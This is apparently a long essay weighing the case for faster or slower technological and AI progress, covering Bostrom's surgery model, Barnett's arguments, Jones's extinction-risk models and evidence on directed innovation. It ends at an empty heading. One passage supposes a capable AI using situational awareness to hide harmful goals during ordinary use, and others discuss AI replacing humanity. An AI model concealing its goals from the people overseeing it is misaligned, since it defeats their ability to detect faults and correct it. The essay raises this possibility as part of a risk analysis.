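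In the 2024 version, a society with technology *A* could consume *A*, but chooses to consume only a share *x* and gives up the rest to reduce danger. In the paper's simulated example, the yearly danger is proportional to A × x². If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the danger doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and put the whole increase into safety, *x* halves and so does the danger. A planner who weighs consumption against survival spends nothing on safety while the society is poor and a growing share later. Danger rises and then falls. The paper's term for this pattern is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution.

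Long-run survival then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If doubling everyone's consumption cuts the value of a little more by over half, the planner moves resources into safety fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving. Otherwise the danger never falls far enough. With 2 percent growth and a present danger of 0.1 percent a year, the simulated society has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures illustrate the model and are not a forecast. Some of the settings were chosen to make the curve easy to see, with danger starting to fall about 25 years from now.

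According to a forum *Summary* of one of his papers, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 model for making consumption the source of danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model makes technology the source, and its authors believe it escapes the criticism. It does answer Thorstad's point about the source, but the hope that danger will fall still depends on governments behaving somewhat like the planner.

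#### When the danger is in the steps

Some dangers come from making an advance rather than from living with it. For a new kind of weapon or organism, the risky moment may be the first test. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk*. Faster progress doesn't change the total transition risk if each step carries the same danger at any pace, but it raises the total if hurrying makes the steps more dangerous.

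Both kinds of risk are probably present, in which case there is a safest speed. Suppose that at today's speed the years in danger contribute 0.1 to *X* and the steps contribute 0.025, and that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed. Going twice as fast halves the first number and doubles the second, so the total falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Going four times as fast brings it back to 0.125. But if the steps contribute 0.4 at today's speed, the total is 0.5, and the safest speed is half of today's, which lowers the total to 0.4.

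The 2025 abstract says that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". If the safest rate is above zero, a permanent standstill is not the safest choice, but the safest rate could still be higher or lower than today's. In the last example, it was half of today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in a business newsletter, overstates this result when it concludes from the paper that risk "is outrun" and that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions.

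The 2024 version finds that good policy makes faster progress safer even when the danger comes from making each advance, because a rush of risky experiments prompts the planner to spend more on precautions. Part of this effect depends on the assumption that one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases fits that assumption, but safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

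#### Two conditions

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not treat their result as an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation once society is richer. The part of the result that comes from policy also depends on that policy being reasonably good. They cite work arguing that governments' response to existential risk falls far short of this, and they accept that a bad enough failure could reverse the conclusion. A richer society may not want faster progress, either. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also describes a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a society that grows rich enough chooses slower growth in return for a better chance of survival.

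The other condition is that everything relevant to the danger must speed up together. The 2024 paper gives a simple counterexample, in which safeguards improve on their own schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. The total risk is finite at one rate of technological growth, so humanity may survive, but infinite at a faster rate, which makes survival impossible. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* uses the model to argue for faster AI, but speeding up one technology is not a balanced acceleration, so the model's simplest result doesn't cover it.

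*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how slowing down an AI laboratory affects the risk of catastrophe. Slowing down spreads the same development steps over more months, which leaves the danger of those steps unchanged and adds months of danger from the AI systems already in use. Delay alone therefore makes things worse, but the laboratory can use the extra time for safety research. In a scenario built from other forecasters' judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. It is 8 percent if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and only then resumes development, provided that safety research is productive enough. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is. This kind of delay changes which capabilities grow first, so it alters the direction of progress as well as its speed.

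### What history cannot show

Economic historians have good evidence that progress has, on average, made lives longer, freer and more prosperous, but this evidence doesn't settle whether faster progress is good. Imagine two worlds with identical histories up to the present, and therefore identical evidence. In one, an asteroid will end human history on a date that no one can change. In the other, an invention at the far end of the same path of progress will end it. Making all progress come a year sooner would be a gain in the first world but a loss in the second, because the invention would also arrive a year sooner.

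So the value of progress depends on what the future holds, even if its direction doesn't change. Writers sympathetic to faster progress have begun to accept this. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* looks for a defence of faster progress that does not rely on discounting, yet it calls Ord's argument powerful. Leigh says that progress is of course good, but that any measure of it is incomplete if it ignores the yearly risk of permanent collapse.

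Research can reduce this uncertainty, because not all the relevant facts concern how humanity's history ends. Researchers can study whether accidents become more common when laboratories hurry, and whether governments spend more on preventing catastrophe as their countries grow richer. If hurrying adds little danger and wealth reliably improves safety, the case for speeding up progress in general is good. The case is much weaker if safeguards develop at their own, slower pace, and in that case no one can actually bring all progress forward equally.

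## The case for faster AI and the conditions it rests on

Supporters of faster AI want to speed up one technology, so a case for speeding up all technology at once is not enough. They have to show that it is better to get advanced AI sooner, with whatever safeguards exist by then. Most of them argue that it could save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better medicine might cure.

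### The historical record

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that people suffered from hunger, darkness and pandemics until they invented high-yield crops, electric light and vaccines. He says markets spread the benefits, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. He expects AI to be "a universal problem solver" that can prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been suppressed, "a form of murder".

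The best part of this argument is that slower progress causes deaths that nobody notices. A death caused by a new technology usually leads to an inquiry, but the death of a patient a year before a cure arrives does not. If most technologies save far more people than they kill, regulators who look only at visible harm will be too cautious. Andreessen regards the caution that held back civilian nuclear power as perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

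History gives some reason to expect that an ordinary new technology will help more than it harms. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone. People survived the worst failures of every past technology and could correct them, but if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to draw the lesson. Andreessen does not think AI is ordinary either, since he expects an "intelligence takeoff" that will expand human capabilities to "unimagined heights". If the benefits will be unlike anything before, there is little reason to assume that the dangers will be familiar. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) suggests that AI is most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it would raise living standards the most.

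The claim about "any deceleration" is too strong even if extinction is impossible. Delaying an AI system that finds new antibiotics would cost lives, but delaying one that helps terrorists design a virus would save them. Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies and also calls himself a techno-optimist, objects in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that long-term optimism about technology is no reason to ignore its risks. Andreessen says that a campaign to demoralise society has used names such as "existential risk" and "trust and safety". Other advocates of speed make better arguments because they weigh the risks against the benefits.

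### Barnett and the distant future

Matthew Barnett cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. He expects faster AI to benefit billions of people alive today through better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He sets aside effects over millions or billions of years because he thinks nobody can predict them. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about a policy's effects over 20 or 30 years. Almost nobody would agree to a devastating war because someone had calculated that its benefits over the next billion years would outweigh the harm.

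Barnett is answering an argument that Nick Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom began with the roughly 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could one day support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Although delay loses potential lives, Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

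Barnett replies that the argument suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might settle the stars. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people who died, but the universe would not stay empty. The right comparison is therefore between the living people AI might kill and those it might save. Barnett adds that any AI that could invent a way to kill everyone could also invent cures.

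This reply works only if the AI civilisation would be worth having. Bostrom was counting worthwhile lives, and his definition of existential risk covers both the annihilation of intelligent life and anything that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. If the AI systems felt nothing, or felt mostly misery, the loss would be at least as great as from an asteroid strike. Barnett may be right that it is a confusion to suppose only biological beings can be conscious, but conscious AI systems could still have bad lives.

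He also asks supporters of delay to show that it would permanently improve the future, not just postpone a world run by AI that is coming anyway. That is a fair demand, and few of them have met it in any detail. But the long-run effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of, say, a housing policy, because if everyone dies this century, there will still be no humans in a thousand years.

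### The price of a year

Barnett would accept a delay to AI if it reduced the risk of extinction enough. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

A rough count of deaths supports both judgements. In a population of 8 billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so if AI would eventually prevent every death that now occurs, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths. The first trade therefore prevents 800 million expected deaths and causes 62 million, while the second prevents 80 million and causes about 620 million.

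If only people now alive count, a year of delay breaks even when it lowers extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points, or 0.4 if AI would prevent only half of today's deaths. One point of extinction risk is therefore worth roughly 15 months of delay, or two and a half years in the second case. In *Astronomical Waste*, it was worth more than 10 million years. Nearly all of the difference comes from whether people who don't yet exist count.

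Barnett thinks that delaying AI would, in practice, do more harm than good, because he believes the probability that AI directly causes human extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

### Learning by using it

Barnett bases his doubt about delay on how earlier technologies became safer. Aircraft, cars, lifts, electrical systems and anaesthesia improved because many people used them, things went wrong, and engineers or doctors fixed the faults in the next version. Abstract thinking and laboratory testing contributed much less. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and following their safety guidelines. He finds no evidence that this good behaviour is deceptive.

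The pattern depends on people being able to see faults and survive them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points to growing evidence that present AI systems are beginning to show situational awareness, meaning some grasp of their own circumstances. A more capable system with harmful goals could use this awareness to hide them. Years of good behaviour in ordinary use would then be weaker evidence of safety for AI than years of flights without a crash are for an aircraft, because an aircraft cannot change its behaviour to conceal a fault.

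Even where people learn from using AI, that is a reason to use it widely, but not obviously a reason to develop it faster. One reader of Barnett's case pointed out that it is harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly. Suppose it takes two years of wide use to discover a model's serious faults. If a new generation comes out every six months, engineers will have built four more before they know what was wrong with the first. With three years between generations, they could correct the faults in each one before building the next.

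Barnett's other reason for speed is a presumption in favour of liberty. He doubts that the world would be better off if Britain had industrialised far more cautiously, and he notes that holding a technology back requires coercion. But most defenders of liberty accept limits on what people may do to others. A company that builds a dangerous AI system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. People who die waiting for a cure never agreed to the delay either, so both sides can appeal to liberty, and we need some other way to judge which group has the stronger complaint.

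### Risky surgery

Bostrom himself has made the most detailed case for speed. In 2003 he noted that his conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. These people need humanity to survive, but they also need the benefits to come before they die of old age. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what this view implies about when to develop superintelligence.

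Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. He prefers this comparison to the one critics make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while everyone now alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

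(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general rule follows in two steps. If the chance of dying is the same every year, people live on average for one divided by that chance, so a yearly risk of 1 in 40 gives 40 years. Let *m₀* be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m₁* the risk after a successful launch, and let *q₀* and *q₁* stand for how good a year of life is in each case. A person can then expect *q₀/m₀* units of good life without the launch and (1 − x) × *q₁/m₁* with it. The launch is better when

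x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

The table applies this rule to several life expectancies. Bostrom discusses 60 years as well as 1,400, since medicine might improve without stopping ageing.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Highest worthwhile risk, same quality of life | Highest worthwhile risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 56% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
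| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

So the 97 percent limit depends on a forecast about medicine and on a forecast about the next fourteen centuries, the kind of prediction Barnett thinks nobody can make. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one lived next year. If people discount later years by 3 percent a year, Bostrom's formula for discounted life-years lowers the limit to about 44 percent. Discounting therefore favours caution here, although it favoured speed when the question was whether to bring all progress forward. The main benefit here is centuries of extra life, most of which discounting makes almost worthless, while the danger is immediate. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour speed again.

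#### Killing 97 percent

One reader noticed a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children.

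Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models add considerations the first leaves out. He also suggested that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are the same. A lottery that killed most people would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which many people think is bad in itself, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the original gamble.

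The point about inequality does separate the two cases. The point about killing is less convincing, because people who launch a system they think has a large chance of killing everyone are doing more than standing aside. The reader also answered that the same objection applies to the later models, with smaller numbers, since launching while the risk is still high is sometimes optimal in those models.

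### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes put off an operation until surgeons have a safer method. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant fraction each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (for small rates, nearly the same as the yearly fraction), life expectancy is highest when people wait until the risk has fallen to

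(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

and then launch. If the risk is already below this level, they should launch at once. The table applies the formula to a technology that starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
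| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces it from 50 percent to 49.5, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, so waiting isn't worthwhile that year or later. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, nearly all the gains come within two years, leaving little reason to wait longer. At rates in between, each further year saves enough lives to justify the delay for most of a decade. The exception is a technology that is almost certain to kill everyone and that research cannot make safer, which under the model should never be launched.

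These results depend heavily on whose lives count. In the second row, the best wait is 8.8 years, and the launch carries a 32 percent risk. Waiting 40 years would lower the risk to about 6 percent, but in the model 63 percent of people now alive would have died by then, and the average life expectancy of people alive today would drop from about 774 years to 507. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, the longer wait is far better.

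Even a modest concern for later generations favors a longer wait before launch. The reader who noticed the footnote also recalculated Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might live after them. In the second row, this lengthens the wait from nine years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16.

#### The missing future people

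Häggström finds the omission of future people especially striking in Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make others care about them. Bostrom's paper openly states that it leaves them out, and defers the wider view to later work. Häggström still objects that Bostrom has set himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one moral view implies.

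In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom has said he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that philosophers often learn something by examining one part at a time. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. That is true of most budgets, but it doesn't follow that governments or voters would be indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive had a good life first.

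Häggström's complaint is fair about the paper's most memorable lines but less fair about the rest of it. The title limits the analysis to "existing people", and Bostrom denies that the analysis supports any particular policy by itself. But he presents surgery as simply the right analogy, and a politician could easily remember the analogy without the moral view it depends on.

Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. He guesses that an average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He cites no survey, but people do want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as for their children or their culture to outlive them. Bostrom thinks concern for family and friends roughly cancels out, because the old want to protect their grandchildren and the young want to save their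 grandparents, but this argument covers only relatives who already exist.

### Fast at first, then slow

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait for it into two parts. The first lasts until developers have a system capable enough to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause between then and full deployment.

Bostrom expects the second part to be much more useful for safety. Before the system exists, researchers have to study weaker models and guess how far the results will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years, and finally a long period in which safety hardly improves. On these assumptions, his advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios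 it is best to hurry through the first part, because people reach the productive period sooner, and the best pause afterwards often lasts between a few months and a few years.

In another version of the model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if those in charge let the results change their decision.

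The advice to move quickly and then pause is most fragile at the pause. Developers have commercial reasons to move quickly, but few to slow down once they have a finished product and rivals close behind. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead, but he admits that any lead is currently only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might push the work into military programmes, and a worldwide ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. If the pause doesn't happen, rushing to build more capable AI means reaching the dangerous moment sooner, with less safety research done.

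Bostrom's advice would also change if medicine improved without superintelligence. Suppose people became confident that such improvements would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Most people alive could then expect to survive a long wait, and Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk would be minimal. Several readers complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. This is a serious gap, because the harm from waiting is mainly the deaths that such medicine would prevent.

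#### Who decides

Another weakness of the surgery analogy is that a patient normally decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on unwilling people to raise their life expectancy would go to prison. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

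People might vote differently on a launch depending on how long they have left to live. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's remaining life. Someone with ten years left would gain expected years of life if the risk of dying from the launch were below 67 percent, while someone with 50 years left would gain only if it were below 29 percent. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster. Requiring majority consent would not remove this conflict, since a healthy majority could vote for a delay that kills the sick. But it would stop a few executives from deciding for everyone.

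### When the benefit is wealth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones examined a similar gamble in which the main prize is economic growth. In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but also brings a yearly chance that everyone dies. People have to choose how long to run the AI.

In the working paper, Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. Running the AI makes sense as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds that multiple. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, the ratio is ten, so people should start running it. As they get richer, the multiple rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten.

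How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which is a common assumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but taking a one in three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a 4 percent risk. And if the yearly danger is 2 percent, the ratio is only five, and they should never start. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly reports that when extra consumption loses value quickly, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

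Longer life changes this, because people don't tire of extra years as quickly as they tire of extra goods. Jones (2025) reports in a set of slides that even people who get little from extra consumption should accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI would halve the death rate. Jones's and Bostrom's models therefore lead to broadly the same conclusion, that the case for taking large risks depends on AI defeating disease and ageing, and mostly disappears if AI only makes rich people richer.

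### What would change the answer

Barnett would accept a delay if it improved safety enough, and Bostrom would recommend a longer wait if other medicine kept people alive. Both therefore treat speed as a means, unlike some accelerationists, who think it is good for its own sake. For Barnett and Bostrom, the value of speed depends on quantities that they and their critics estimate differently.

| Quantity | Estimate that favours speed | Estimate that favours waiting |
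|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI kills everyone | Very low, as Barnett believes | Substantial, as Häggström fears |
| Safety gained from each year of delay | Almost none, or nearly all of it in a short pause at the end | Steady gains over many years |
| Extra life that AI would bring | Centuries | A few years, or mainly more goods |
| Chance of much longer lives without superintelligence | Small | Good |
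| Weight given to people not yet born | Little or none | Large |
| Value of an AI civilisation that replaced humanity | High | Low, or worse than nothing |
| Chance that developers will pause before deployment | High | Low |

Some of these are moral questions that no experiment can answer, such as how much unborn people count, and others are facts that nobody knows yet. But people can change how much safety is gained from each year by paying for more research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value that Americans place on their own lives, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. He finds that in most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

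## Whether the direction of technology can be changed

Paying for more safety research helps only if money can change what researchers discover, or when they discover it. Some people doubt that it can. If technologies arrive in a fixed order, governments and companies can choose only how soon they arrive, and the remaining question is whether it is better for all progress to come sooner. In the vector model, this means people could change the arrow's length but not its direction.

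### The case for a fixed path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. The essay appeared on the blog of Barnett's company, Mechanize.

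Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies have also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and tax officials. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* adds that some measurable trends, such as the improvement of computer chips, have stayed on course despite attempts to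 change them.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that few inventors are irreplaceable. It is weaker evidence that society could not have developed different technologies, because rival inventors usually read the same science and hope to sell to the same kinds of customer. If nobody had wanted cheap aluminium, Hall and Héroult might both have worked on something else. The famous cases are also a biased sample. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reports that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but much less common for other ideas.

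Clancy, who reviews academic research on innovation, has also considered what would happen if history ran again. *Are Technologies Inevitable* argues that the number of possible technologies is enormous, that people have explored them haphazardly, and that some get an early lead by accident. But Clancy gives reasons why different histories might still produce similar technologies. Only a small share of possible technologies may be useful, nature has the same regularities whoever studies it, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead.

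Barnett and his coauthors accept that people have held back some technologies, but they argue that nuclear power was an easy case because coal and gas do much the same job. For them, the real test is whether people can hold back a technology that has no substitute and quickly gives its owners a large advantage. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within five years. Barnett and his coauthors accept that human cloning appears to be an exception, but they argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage.

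In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago calls this position unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that a technology people failed to develop must not have offered a decisive advantage. That criticism is a little unfair, since anyone could see the military advantage of an atomic bomb before one existed. The larger problem is that the narrower claim leaves out most technologies, which have substitutes that people can apparently choose among.

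Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable. The company answers that it wants to bring full automation sooner. But if it succeeds and other technologies arrive when they otherwise would have, it will have changed the order in which technologies arrive, which is a change of direction.

### Changing the order

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) accepts much of the case for a fixed path, including that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-copying machines could be fatal. Bostrom therefore proposes influencing how fast technologies develop and, where possible, in what order. This approach, *differential technological development*, means slowing dangerous technologies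 and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by others. In biology, for example, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostic tests, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

This can work even if every technology eventually arrives. Suppose that a new weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and that each year between them carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Over those five years, the risk adds up to almost 10 percent. If governments delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by three, both arrive in year twelve and the dangerous period disappears. People in year fifteen have the same technologies either way, but without the change in timing they have run a risk of almost 10 percent to get them. So when Barnett and his coauthors say that barriers only cause delay,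 they concede Bostrom's point, provided that people can delay some technologies more than others.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it isn't perfect, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also finds it plausible that opponents of nuclear power prevented or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If so, taxes, rules and public opinion can all change a technology's commercial potential.

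### What draws researchers to a problem

In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. William Fellner was asking a version of the same question at the Minnesota conference in 1960. Daron Acemoglu later developed the idea into a theory of *directed technical change*, in which researchers go where they expect the highest return. A simplified version is

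return to a year of research = improvements per year × profit per sale × number of sales

Prices and market size can both influence what research is done. Prices affect the profit on each sale, and market size affects the number of sales. For example, a device that saves fuel is worth more when fuel is expensive. The two can have opposite effects. If few workers have some skill, their high wages make a tool that saves their time valuable, but the tool will have few buyers.

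The number of improvements that research produces depends partly on what engineers already know. Suppose a year of research yields four improvements to petrol engines but only one to electric cars, because engineers have studied petrol engines for far longer. If every improvement earns $10 million, petrol research earns $40 million and electric research $10 million. A fuel tax that doubles the value of an electric improvement raises the electric total to only $20 million, so petrol research still earns more. But if the government pays for electric research until it also yields four improvements a year, companies may continue it without help. In this theory, temporary support can have a permanent effect, and a society that does nothing may keep developing a technology mainly because it started with it.

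### Energy prices and patents

The oil crisis of the 1970s offered a test of whether the direction of technology can be changed. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, summarises his own studies of how American inventors responded. Of the solar energy patents in his data, they applied for 10 in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

A jump like this could have several causes, so Popp estimated the relationship between energy prices and patents for 11 energy technologies. He measured each technology's patents as a share of all successful domestic applications, so a general boom in patenting would not affect the result. In the long run, energy prices that are 10 percent higher are associated with about 3.4 percent more energy patenting, and more than half of the effect comes within five years. Energy prices would have to change a lot to shift the direction of technology substantially,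 since the same estimate implies that doubling them would raise energy patenting by about 28 percent.

Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* also found that inventors produced more when they had better existing knowledge to build on. It measured how useful that knowledge was by counting how often later patents cited earlier ones. But a field can also run short of good ideas. Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. A push towards a neglected technology may therefore gather strength for a while and then weaken, contrary to what the simple petrol and electric example suggests.

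Other studies have found similar results. Ley, Stucki and Woerter followed industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 percent higher, there were 3.4 percent more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions was 4.8 percent higher. Together, these figures suggest that other inventions fell slightly, so higher prices shifted some research toward green technology rather than only adding to the total. *Fueling the Innovative Process* (Crabb and Johnson, 2007) examined oil prices and American patents on fuel efficiency in cars, and its estimate was close to Popp's. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors later compared car companies' patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology, and those with a history in one kind tended to stay with it.

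Prices explain only part of technological change. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, attributed between a quarter and a half of two decades of efficiency gains in household appliances to rising energy prices. A sizeable part of the rest seemed to happen by itself. Inventors are also slow to change fields. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition*, estimate that if energy prices rose to reflect the harm from carbon emissions, clean electricity patents would increase by about a third. Most of the increase would come from inventors who already worked on clean energy, and little from those with fossil fuel patents.

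The clearest case of a change in direction without a gain in speed involves scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke of coal power stations. Before 1990, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur. Engineers made them cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained by going beyond 90 percent. In 1990 Congress replaced this approach with a limited number of permits that companies could trade, which made every further tonne of sulphur worth removing. Popp found that inventors then produced fewer scrubber patents, which taken alone would suggest that progress had slowed, but that the new scrubbers removed more sulphur. In 1995 alone, power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95 percent.

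### Vaccines and the size of the market

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies meant to increase vaccination. In 1986 the government took over most of the legal liability for several childhood vaccines. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 its health insurance for older people began to pay for flu vaccination. Together the policies made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. None of them was a response to a new vaccine. If one had been, the science might have caused the policy rather than the other way round.

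Finkelstein compared these diseases with others that the policies didn't affect, to account for the general growth in vaccine research. New clinical trials for the six diseases rose 2.5-fold. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about six cents of extra yearly investment.

She found no effect on earlier stages of research, as measured by animal trials and patents. Companies tested more of what they already had, but she found no sign that they discovered more. Her measures of early research were less reliable than her count of clinical trials, so she may have missed an effect. She also estimated that for most of the diseases the extra investment was wasteful, because companies were mainly taking customers from each other. For one disease, however, she estimated that new vaccines brought more benefit than giving more people the old one.

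More recently, China's government negotiated large price cuts for new drugs and in return covered them with national insurance, which gave the makers many more customers. *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared trials of these drugs with trials of vaccines, which the policy did not apply to. It found 0.56 more drug trials per disease per year, so the larger market more than made up for the lower prices.

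This research is strong evidence that incentives affect the direction of technology. But the studies concern products with a single main purpose. A government can tax sulphur by the tonne and pay for flu vaccines by the dose. A general-purpose technology such as AI has no equivalent unit of harm, and the same improvement may help a doctor, a fraudster and a weapons designer. The studies also don't show whether companies would respond in the same way if the dangerous option were far more profitable than the safe one.

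### Defensive acceleration

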